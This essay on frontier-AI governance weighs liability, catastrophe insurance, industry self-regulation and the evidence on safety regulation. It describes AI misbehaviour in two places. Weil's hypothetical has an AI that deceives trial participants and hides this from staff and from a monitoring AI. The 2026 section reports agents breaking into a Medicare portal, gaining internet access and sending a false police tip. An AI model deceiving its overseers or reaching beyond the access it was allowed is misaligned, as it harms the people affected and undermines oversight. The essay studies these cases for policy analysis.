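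Administrative costs matter less for frontier AI than they usually do. Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation because most people never cause an accident, so inspecting them all would be wasteful. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a small office could monitor them all, and its budget would be tiny compared with the damage from a single disaster.

### Weil's plan to charge for near misses

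Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants liability to be the main tool of AI governance, though he accepts that no court could collect damages for a true catastrophe. He proposes that courts collect earlier, by adding punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. A developer that expects damages this large has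 a strong reason to check its systems for deception before releasing them.

Current law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of ordinary damages, such as the multiple of 200 in the example. Weil replies that state courts could change these rules, and that legislatures could do it faster and more clearly. In practice, his proposal would probably need its own statute, so it is not really an alternative to legislation.

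Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate the 0.2%. If the jury settled on 0.02%, the punitive damages would be $200 million, and at 2% they would be $20 billion. Weil answers that regulators have to guess at the same risk, and before anything has gone wrong, when they know less. This is a good reply but an incomplete one. A regulator deciding whether to require a $100 million precaution needs to know only whether it would prevent more than $100 million of expected harm, while a jury has to name a figure.

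The plan also depends on near misses. Suppose each developer that takes this risk imposes $2 billion of expected harm, but only one in ten ever has a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. If the court charges that developer $2 billion, the ten pay an average of only $200 million each. To make up for the nine that pay nothing, the court would have to charge the tenth $20 billion. That could bankrupt all but the richest companies, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem. Weil concedes that his approach works poorly if these smaller accidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect that.

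Developers might also prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a company could train its systems never to deceive anyone in a clinical trial but leave their underlying tendency to deceive untouched. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a discussion on LessWrong, Weil agrees that this is a problem. He would base damages heavily on how closely the small harm and the large risk are correlated, so that a company saves little by removing only the small harm. That is sensible in principle, but juries would then have to estimate this correlation as well as the size of the risk, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

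### Strict liability and the worry about innovation

Weil would also make developers pay whether or not they were careless. In most American accident cases, the injurer pays only if it was negligent, meaning it took less care than the court considers proper. Under strict liability, which courts reserve mainly for especially dangerous activities such as blasting, the injurer pays for any accident it causes. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that both rules lead to the right amount of care if the court knows what proper care is. But a negligence rule gives people no reason to take precautions the court cannot observe, or to do the activity less often. A developer that tested each model in the accepted way would pay nothing for accidents under a negligence rule, even if it released ten risky models a year.

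Following accepted safety practices may not be enough for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Weil argues that a negligence rule would reward companies only for following those practices, whereas strict liability would give them a reason to look for better ones. This is one of his strongest points, and it also counts against detailed regulation, because officials cannot require a precaution that nobody has invented.

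Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would hold back useful innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI also benefits people who do not pay for it, the government can subsidise those benefits directly while still holding developers liable for their accidents.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume the opposite, that subsidies are not available. They also assume that courts sometimes make mistakes, so a firm with a safe design may still have to pay heavy damages. Some firms will then stay out of the business, even though society would have gained from their products. A regulator can help by checking designs beforehand and protecting safe firms from some or all of the later damages. Under this theory, such protection might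 make sense for vaccines but not for aircraft. The theory also explains why governments regulate large, solvent companies, which the judgment-proof problem does not. But the protection is worth giving only if the regulator can tell a safe design from an unsafe one, which is still very hard for frontier models.

### How nuclear power insures against disaster

American nuclear power is an example of the government organising insurance for a possible catastrophe. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which encouraged private investment by limiting what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. The industry has its own insurance system because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

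The money comes in two layers. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors taking part, the second layer totals about $15 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide further relief. Congress has extended the system to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

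This is much better for victims than suing a bankrupt company, at least up to $16 billion, but it is a weak deterrent. After a $100 billion accident, the owner whose reactor melted down would pay the same $158 million per reactor as owners who had done nothing wrong. The prospect of losing an expensive plant also gives owners a good reason to be careful, but that reason doesn't come from liability. Most of the legal pressure for safety comes from the commission's rules.

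Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that weaker liability is acceptable for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, but no regulator can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He adds that the nuclear rules have almost entirely stifled the nuclear industry. Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the International AI Safety Report, is more favourable to the nuclear precedent and has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies. CSIS argues that, in practice, a single accident would be harder to define for AI. A nuclear accident happens at one of about a hundred reactors, all at known sites, but thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same AI model, and one defect could hurt all of them at once.

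### Can insurers do the regulating?

In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers can often regulate safety better than officials. They reason that once an insurer has collected the premium, it gains from every accident that does not happen. It can therefore charge careful customers less, inspect their premises, or refuse to cover those who ignore its advice. This is their reply to the problem of moral hazard, in which economists usually expect insurance to make people careless because somebody else will pay. Car insurers, for instance, often take 20% off the premium for a car with an antitheft transmitter. They also paid for crash research and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

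The same article cites evidence that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer when insurers based employers' premiums on their past accidents. But workplace injuries are frequent enough for insurers to learn quickly which employers are dangerous, and insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers do this well in general. As Trout summarises the sceptics' case, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with one another, and even encouraged clients to hide information that might be used against them. Insurance also encourages carelessness, so insurers reduce harm overall only if they make customers safer than they would have been without insurance.

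Insurance against cyberattacks is the closest precedent for AI, and its record is poor. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers mostly rely on questionnaires, which miss how well a company has set up its defences. Insurers base premiums largely on revenue or industry, so a customer that improves its security saves little. They did not foresee the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 and had to double or triple many premiums. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to create an industry standard of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

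Trout defends cyber insurers by citing their losses in 2017. Two worldwide attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry paid out only 32% of its premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough to cover large attacks, but not that they made their customers safer.

Trout proposes requiring the few leading AI developers to buy a large amount of insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from a specialised insurer that they own jointly. No developer could meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. With so much money at stake on so few customers, the insurer would have good reason to study them closely, and it could borrow experts from them. If it still could not measure how safe each developer was, it could at least charge more to those with larger operations. But these premiums would work more like a tax on size than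 like safety regulation, because a developer could not lower them by being careful.

The policy also has to be large enough. If the developer in the earlier example bought $20 billion of insurance, the $100 million precaution would save the insurer only $5 million, as it did the developer, so the insurer would have no financial reason to require it either. Insurance of this size can give a start-up a reason to prevent a $10 billion accident, but it adds very little incentive to prevent a $500 billion one.

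Insurance cannot replace liability either, because an insurer has no reason to prevent a harm it will never have to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) criticised a draft California report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks.

### What insurers and courts are doing about AI

Most large insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. CSIS says more than 60 of them asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer would lose cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used. Not every insurer that obtained an exclusion is using it yet. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so.

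Insurers are cautious mainly because they cannot see how a customer uses AI and because a fault in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally works because most customers have no accident in a given year, so their premiums pay for those who do. This fails if everyone has an accident at once.

A few specialists do sell AI cover. Munich Re pays if a customer's model performs worse than an agreed standard, and Armilla insures against errors and invented facts for up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is 1.5% of the $20 billion in Trout's test, so private insurers are far from taking on the role he proposes for them.

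Lawsuits over AI are increasing quickly. CSIS cites an estimate of about 800 consumer suits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Air Canada was held liable for 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's bad advice. Liability has a fair chance of working in cases like these because the victim knows what happened and the defendant can pay. A proposed European directive would have given people harmed by AI the same protection as those harmed by other technologies, but the European Commission formally withdrew it in 2025.

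In principle, a lawsuit could also try to prevent a disaster by asking a court to forbid the development of more advanced models. Such an order would avoid the judgment-proof problem because it would not depend on whether the companies could pay for a catastrophe. But a judge would then have to decide, as a regulator would, which models are too dangerous to build. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that courts do not gather information themselves and have only what the two sides present. In such a case, the AI companies would have most of the information and strong reasons not to volunteer it.

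## Can an industry police itself?

Courts and insurers struggle with frontier AI partly because developers know much more about their models than anyone else. Self-regulation uses that knowledge, but a firm that understands its own dangers may still prefer that somebody else pay to reduce them. The American nuclear power and chemical industries both set up large self-regulation programmes after disasters, with quite different results.

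### Why firms that want safety cut corners

Suppose two firms make up an industry, and each earns $100 million a year before paying for safety. Being careful costs a firm $20 million a year. A firm that cuts corners saves that money but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would frighten customers away from the whole industry and cost each firm $1.5 billion. On average, that is $15 million a year for each of them. Their average yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

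| | Firm B is careful | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A earns 80, B earns 80 | A earns 65, B earns 85 |
| Firm A cuts corners | A earns 85, B earns 65 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

Each firm earns $80 million if both are careful and $70 million if both cut corners. Yet whatever B does, A earns $5 million more by cutting corners, because it saves $20 million and bears only half of the $30 million in expected losses it causes. B has the same incentive, so both cut corners. The table leaves out harm to the public, so even two careful firms might be taking too much risk.

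The temptation to cut corners grows with the number of firms. If ten firms split the same $3 billion loss, a firm that cuts corners bears only $3 million of the expected cost and gains $17 million. A firm that owned the whole industry would bear all $30 million and would pay for the precaution voluntarily. A very large firm can have a similar incentive. King and Lenox argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that Du Pont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that protecting it made sense even if smaller firms contributed nothing.

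Competition strengthens the incentive to cut corners. In the two-firm industry, if a firm that cuts corners can also take $10 million of business from a careful rival by charging less or selling sooner, its gain rises from $5 million to $15 million.

Punishment can solve the problem. If an industry body catches half of all corner-cutting, any fine above $10 million will, on average, outweigh the $5 million gained by cutting corners. Firms that deal with each other year after year might even restrain themselves without fines. A firm that cuts corners gains $5 million now, but if its rival responds by doing the same from then on, it loses $10 million in every later year. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the later years. A firm that expects the winner of a race to take the whole market may not care enough about them. King and Lenox add that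 antitrust law often limits how severely competitors may penalise one another.

### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The owners of other reactors realised that one more accident anywhere could close them all. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and train their staff. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry.

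INPO relies heavily on embarrassment. According to a chief executive quoted in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), INPO's president showed utility bosses at its annual meeting how each company's plants had scored, from one (best) to five (worst). The bosses with the best scores got plaques, and those with the worst had to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

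At first, INPO also sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that they were oddly tactful, because the chief executives who oversaw INPO were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later chief executive of INPO, said this made discussions more candid. But the public could not read the reports. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had skipped about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

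American reactors improved a great deal after 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned shutdowns became rarer, especially at the plants where the risk had been highest, and there has been no major accident since Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC changed its oversight at the same time, ownership passed to fewer and more experienced companies, and state regulators began paying owners more for keeping their plants running reliably.

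INPO complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for more than two years before the NRC shut it down, though the case is often cited as proof that INPO can discipline its members. INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984 and put the plant in their lowest category a year later. INPO's president wrote to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, but the problems continued. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the NRC received a report on 24 March 1987 that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant to shut down a week later.

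The NRC was also slow to act. It had criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman had raised the matter with the chief executive that November. It finally acted after a report from outside engineers working in the control room, who had already tried telling the company. But unlike INPO, the NRC had the power to close the plant.

INPO was more effective once the plant was closed. In January 1988, INPO's president sent the company's board a damning letter, which the company forwarded to the NRC (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988). He argued that moving the same managers into new positions would not change how they ran the plant, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Taylor and Wolak report that an INPO panel's criticism led the board to push the top managers into early retirement, and that their successors carried out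 INPO's reforms. By then the company needed the NRC's approval to restart the plant, so it had a strong reason to listen to INPO.

King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Ellis seems to have recognized that self-regulation needed such help. In a presentation, he described it as "not perfect and not sufficient".

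INPO's members also had little to gain from undercutting one another, because state regulators traditionally set what they could earn. Taylor and Wolak warn that this has changed for plants that sell into wholesale markets. A reactor's running costs are about $15 per megawatt-hour, and the power normally sells for $50 to $60, but in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. At that price, an owner who shut down to investigate a safety concern would lose nearly $3,000 for every megawatt-hour the reactor didn't produce.

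New companies may test the arrangement further. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine firms in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others said they might join later, and one pointed out that INPO designed its methods for much larger reactors. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's own safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. That argument is reasonable for utilities that INPO has inspected for decades, but much weaker for start-ups that have never run a reactor.

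### The chemical industry's velvet glove

The chemical industry had a similar reason to police itself after Bhopal. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies.

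The codes set out what firms had to organise, but not the results they had to achieve. They required a firm to keep reducing its waste, for example, but set no amount. King and Lenox note that a firm could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association had a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", as one of its board members put it, and by the time of their study it had never expelled a firm for falling short.

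King and Lenox tested the programme with government data on the toxic emissions of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Members started out dirtier than similar firms and then improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Still, King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped.

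Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because firms that find it hard to cut pollution may be especially keen to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join without directly changing how much a particular plant polluted. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow, which might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so pollution at the Louisiana plant can help show the effect of membership.

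They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of progress. The size of the effect is doubtful, because the draft used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, and most of its estimates showed no clear change. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

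King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme might make pollution worse by making it harder for outsiders to tell clean firms from dirty ones. If every member displays the same badge, a dirty firm that joins faces less pressure to improve.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates suggest that it prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. This fits the corner-cutting game, because an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and gets into the news, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours and few people notice them. The result is also a reason to hope that self-regulation can prevent disasters, though most of these accidents were far smaller than Bhopal.

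The association later accepted that members needed outside checks, and from 2005 it required independent certification for all of them.

### What AI companies promised the White House

AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a disaster caused by one of them could bring harsh rules for all of them. But the companies compete fiercely, nobody limits what the winner can earn, and each keeps its methods secret from the others.

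AI companies' best-known joint promises date from 2023, when the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights against theft, and reporting publicly on safety, but nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later tried to check from the outside whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest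 at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences against theft, and some of those that scored zero on weight security do not mainly build models. Apple had signed only five months before it was scored. The study therefore shows that the public had no way of knowing whether companies had fulfilled nearly half the items, but it does not prove Alex Bores's complaint that AI companies broke their promises to the White House.

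The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum may have helped, but its members are also among the richest companies and the earliest to sign, so they might have scored well without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what counts as keeping them and require companies to publish the evidence, for instance in a report after six months.

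### The pauses and late disclosures of 2026

In 2026, some developers paused or restricted their own work for safety. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When the work resumed, OpenAI ran its frontier training without live internet access. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Anthropic found that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, and in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

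In the simple game, no firm would pause alone, because idle computers are expensive and rivals can use the time to catch up. The companies may have paused because they feared for their reputations, expected regulation if they did nothing, or were worried by what they had seen. Whatever the reason, their behaviour is evidence against the view that competing firms always abandon caution. But these pauses lasted only days or weeks, and they came after something had gone wrong. We don't know whether a company would accept a six-month delay while a competitor was about to overtake it.

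Developers were much slower to tell the people affected. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The Australian government did not learn of this until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but was angry about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026), so an earlier warning could have let officials check them sooner.

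Anthropic also had a smaller case in July, when one of its models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was partly because Anthropic did not notice the incident at once. A reporting deadline doesn't help until the company has discovered the incident, so developers also need to monitor their agents well.

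The RAISE Act would probably not have required a report of either incident, because nobody was hurt and neither model is known to have deceived its developer. Even when the Act does require a report, the report goes to the state, not the victim.

An AI version of INPO could do some of what the Act leaves out. Inspectors from rival companies would understand the technology, and developers might tell them about near misses the developers would not want to publish. Commercial secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than it was for utilities serving separate regions, so the inspectors would probably have to work for an independent body. That body would also need the support of a strong regulator. The NRC could keep the Peach Bottom plant closed until the company changed its practices. If an AI developer ignored its own safety framework, New York's attorney general could seek a fine but could not use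 the Act to take the model off the market.

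## Has regulation made dangerous industries safer?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close reactors made the industry's own inspectors harder to ignore. But a regulator can have strong powers without saving many lives. The federal government regulates American coal mines, cars and airliners, and all three are far safer than they were in the 1960s. Some of the improvement would have happened without regulation, and researchers disagree about how much.

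### Why a quiet record proves little

Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens on average once in 50 years, so each year has a 2% chance of one. A legislature passes a law against it, and the law does nothing at all. The chance that the next 20 years are quiet is still

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

or about two in three. If the law had halved the yearly risk, the chance would be 0.99^20, or about 82%. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should, after 20 quiet years, be only 55% confident that the law worked (0.82 divided by 0.82 + 0.67). With a useless law, the chance of an unbroken quiet run would not drop to 5% until nearly 150 years had passed.

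A disaster would not show whether a law works either, because one that halves the risk still leaves an 18% chance of at least one disaster in 20 years.

The lack of disasters in American coal mines for much of the 1990s was misleading. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, define a disaster as a mine accident that kills five or more people. By that definition, there were no disasters after 1992 for the rest of the decade, but there were five between 2000 and 2014. The worst killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia.

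Laws also tend to follow unusually bad years, and a more ordinary year usually comes next, with or without a new law. In 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress responded with the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, a table from the federal mine regulator, MSHA, lists 311 deaths in 1968 and 203 in 1969, and the death rate fell by about a third. The Act cannot have caused that fall, because President Nixon signed it at the end of December 1969.

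Most of the evidence on safety regulation comes from accidents that kill or injure a few people at a time, because they happen more often than disasters and changes in their number are easier to detect. Coal mining, for example, killed about 270 people a year in the 1960s. If those deaths had been independent, chance would typically have moved the yearly total by about 16, so a lasting fall of 20%, or about 54 deaths a year, would soon have been noticeable.

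### What a safety inspection achieves

Inspectors often go where an accident has just happened, so inspected workplaces can look more dangerous than others. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in hazardous industries for inspection at random, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

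The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make a firm keep better logs, which can make it look as if the inspection caused more injuries. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and that the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. The inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

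The experiment was less random than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they picked comparison firms in the same industry and region and of similar size. Some of these may have been firms the agency had chosen but not inspected. For this reason, the Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as only moderate. But injuries followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

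The same three researchers then studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection, with a sample of 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that over about four years serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery chose, or 4% at those that inspectors visited. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not firm.

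The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. The researchers committed in advance to the method behind this smaller figure, which makes it the fairer test of whether inspections work. It probably understates the effect, because 24% of the workplaces not selected in the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway.

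Other studies disagree with one another. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a workplace on the federal priority list for inspection. It estimated that an inspection cut injuries by about 20%, but found no clear effect using only 2007 data. It also notes that most earlier studies found little or no effect. A reduction of 5% to 10% seems a reasonable guess for a hazardous workplace.

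That is the effect of one inspection, not of the whole law. Uninspected firms had to obey the same rules and knew that an inspector might come, so if the rules made every firm safer, these comparisons would not show it.

The cost of enforcement also varies widely around the average. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants fined after a surprise inspection with similar plants that were not fined. Fines above $100 per worker were associated with a 70% increase in the chance of closure, but plants with smaller fines became about half as likely to close. Watson suggests that some managers had overlooked safety improvements that would have paid for themselves.

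### Coal mining before and after 1969

The 1969 Act required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine. It also made fines mandatory, as the Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969* explains. Dividing the deaths in MSHA's table by the number of miners gives these rates:

| Period | Average deaths per year | Deaths per 1,000 miners per year |
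|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1,320 | 2.3 |
| 1940s | 1,165 | 2.4 |
| 1950s | 483 | 1.5 |
| 1960s | 266 | 1.7 |
| 1970s | 155 | 0.8 |
| 1980s | 94 | 0.5 |
| 2016–2025 | 10 | 0.1 |

Between the 1950s and the 1960s, the number of miners killed fell by almost half because the industry was losing workers, while the death rate rose slightly. The rate then fell by more than half in the 1970s. If it had stayed at its 1960s level, about 3,450 miners would have died in the 1970s instead of 1,547.

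The Act does not deserve credit for all 1,900 of those lives. Surface mining, which is much safer, made up a growing share of the industry. MSHA also began counting office workers as miners in 1973, which makes the later death rates look a little better. *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981* (Weeks and Fox, 1983) avoids the first problem by looking at underground miners separately. Their death rate did not decline from 1950 to 1969, but it declined significantly from 1970 to 1980.

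Weeks and Fox also found that deaths increased in the early 1980s, when the government loosened the rules and had fewer inspectors. Unlike a fall in deaths, this rise can't be explained by better technology, so it is useful evidence that the rules mattered, though limited because the rise was brief. In MSHA's figures for all coal miners, the death rate rose from 0.53 per 1,000 in 1980 to 0.61 in 1981, then fell to 0.35 by 1983.

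*Can Government Regulate Safety?* (Lewis-Beck and Alford, 1980) compares three federal mine safety laws using a longer record. Its method, an interrupted time series, estimates the trend in the death rate before each law and tests whether the rate departed from that trend afterwards. Lewis-Beck and Alford concluded that the 1941 and 1969 laws significantly reduced the death rate, but they did not conclude this about the 1952 law. Congress passed the 1952 law after an explosion killed more than 100 miners, but it exempted small mines and set no fines for safety violations. The 1941 result is harder to trust than the 1969 one because the death rate rose during the first years of World War II before it fell.

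The inspectors seem to have mattered more than the fines. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) credits the inspectors who enforced the 1969 Act with lowering death and injury rates, but attributes almost no effect to the fines, which were small.

The evidence for later additions to the law is much weaker. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources* argues that there is no reliable evidence that the 1977 mine safety law made mines safer. The death rate had already fallen by two-thirds since 1970, so any effect of the new law would be hard to detect. Gowrisankaran and colleagues report that the most recent law, from 2006, had no measurable effect on severe accidents.

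In *Data Mining Mining Data*, Kniesner and Leeth (2004) ran more than 200 versions of their analysis of mine safety enforcement, picked the one that made enforcement look most effective, and still found that it cost more than it was worth. They estimated that moving a quarter of the enforcement budget to programmes such as heart disease screening would gain miners almost 700,000 years of life. But inspectors were already visiting every underground mine four times a year, so the study measures the value of slightly more or less enforcement, not what would happen with no inspectors.

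Mines can also become safer without extra inspections. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that in the second year after a disaster, the death rate at other mines in the same state was 83% lower than usual and the rate of less serious accidents was 17% lower. The 83% figure is probably imprecise because it rests on only five disasters. Inspectors had not visited those mines more often, but the number of managers in the state's coal industry had risen by 41%. The owners had apparently decided to supervise the work more closely, perhaps because they feared prosecution or another explosion. Output per hour of work fell by 11% as mines took more care, and the researchers valued the lost output at 2.7 times the benefit of the injuries and deaths avoided.

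### Cars and the drivers who might speed up

The federal government has set safety standards for new cars since 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that these standards had prevented more than 860,000 deaths by 2019. Collision Repair's *Half-Century Study* reports that the agency puts the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion. Even if the true benefits were only a tenth of the estimate, they would still exceed the costs.

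NHTSA (2015) explains how the agency reached an earlier estimate that safety devices saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The agency started with the people who had died in crashes and used the known effectiveness of each device to work out how many more would have died without it. For example, a seat belt cuts the risk of death in the front seat of a car by about 45%, so for every 55 belted people who died, 100 would have died without belts, which means the belts saved 45.

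This method measures the effect of safety technology, so it overstates the effect of regulation. The 2015 total includes devices that manufacturers fitted before any rule required them, and a few that no rule ever required. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) points out that deaths per mile were already falling before federal regulation, because richer customers wanted safer cars. By 2019 the death rate had fallen to a quarter of its 1970 level, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety*, but some of that decline would have happened without the standards.

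The method also assumes that people drive a safer car the same way they drive a dangerous one. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged this in 1975, arguing that drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so some will drive faster if a crash becomes less likely to kill them. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Lave and Weber and give a similar example from the home, where people leave childproof caps off medicine bottles because the caps are hard to open.

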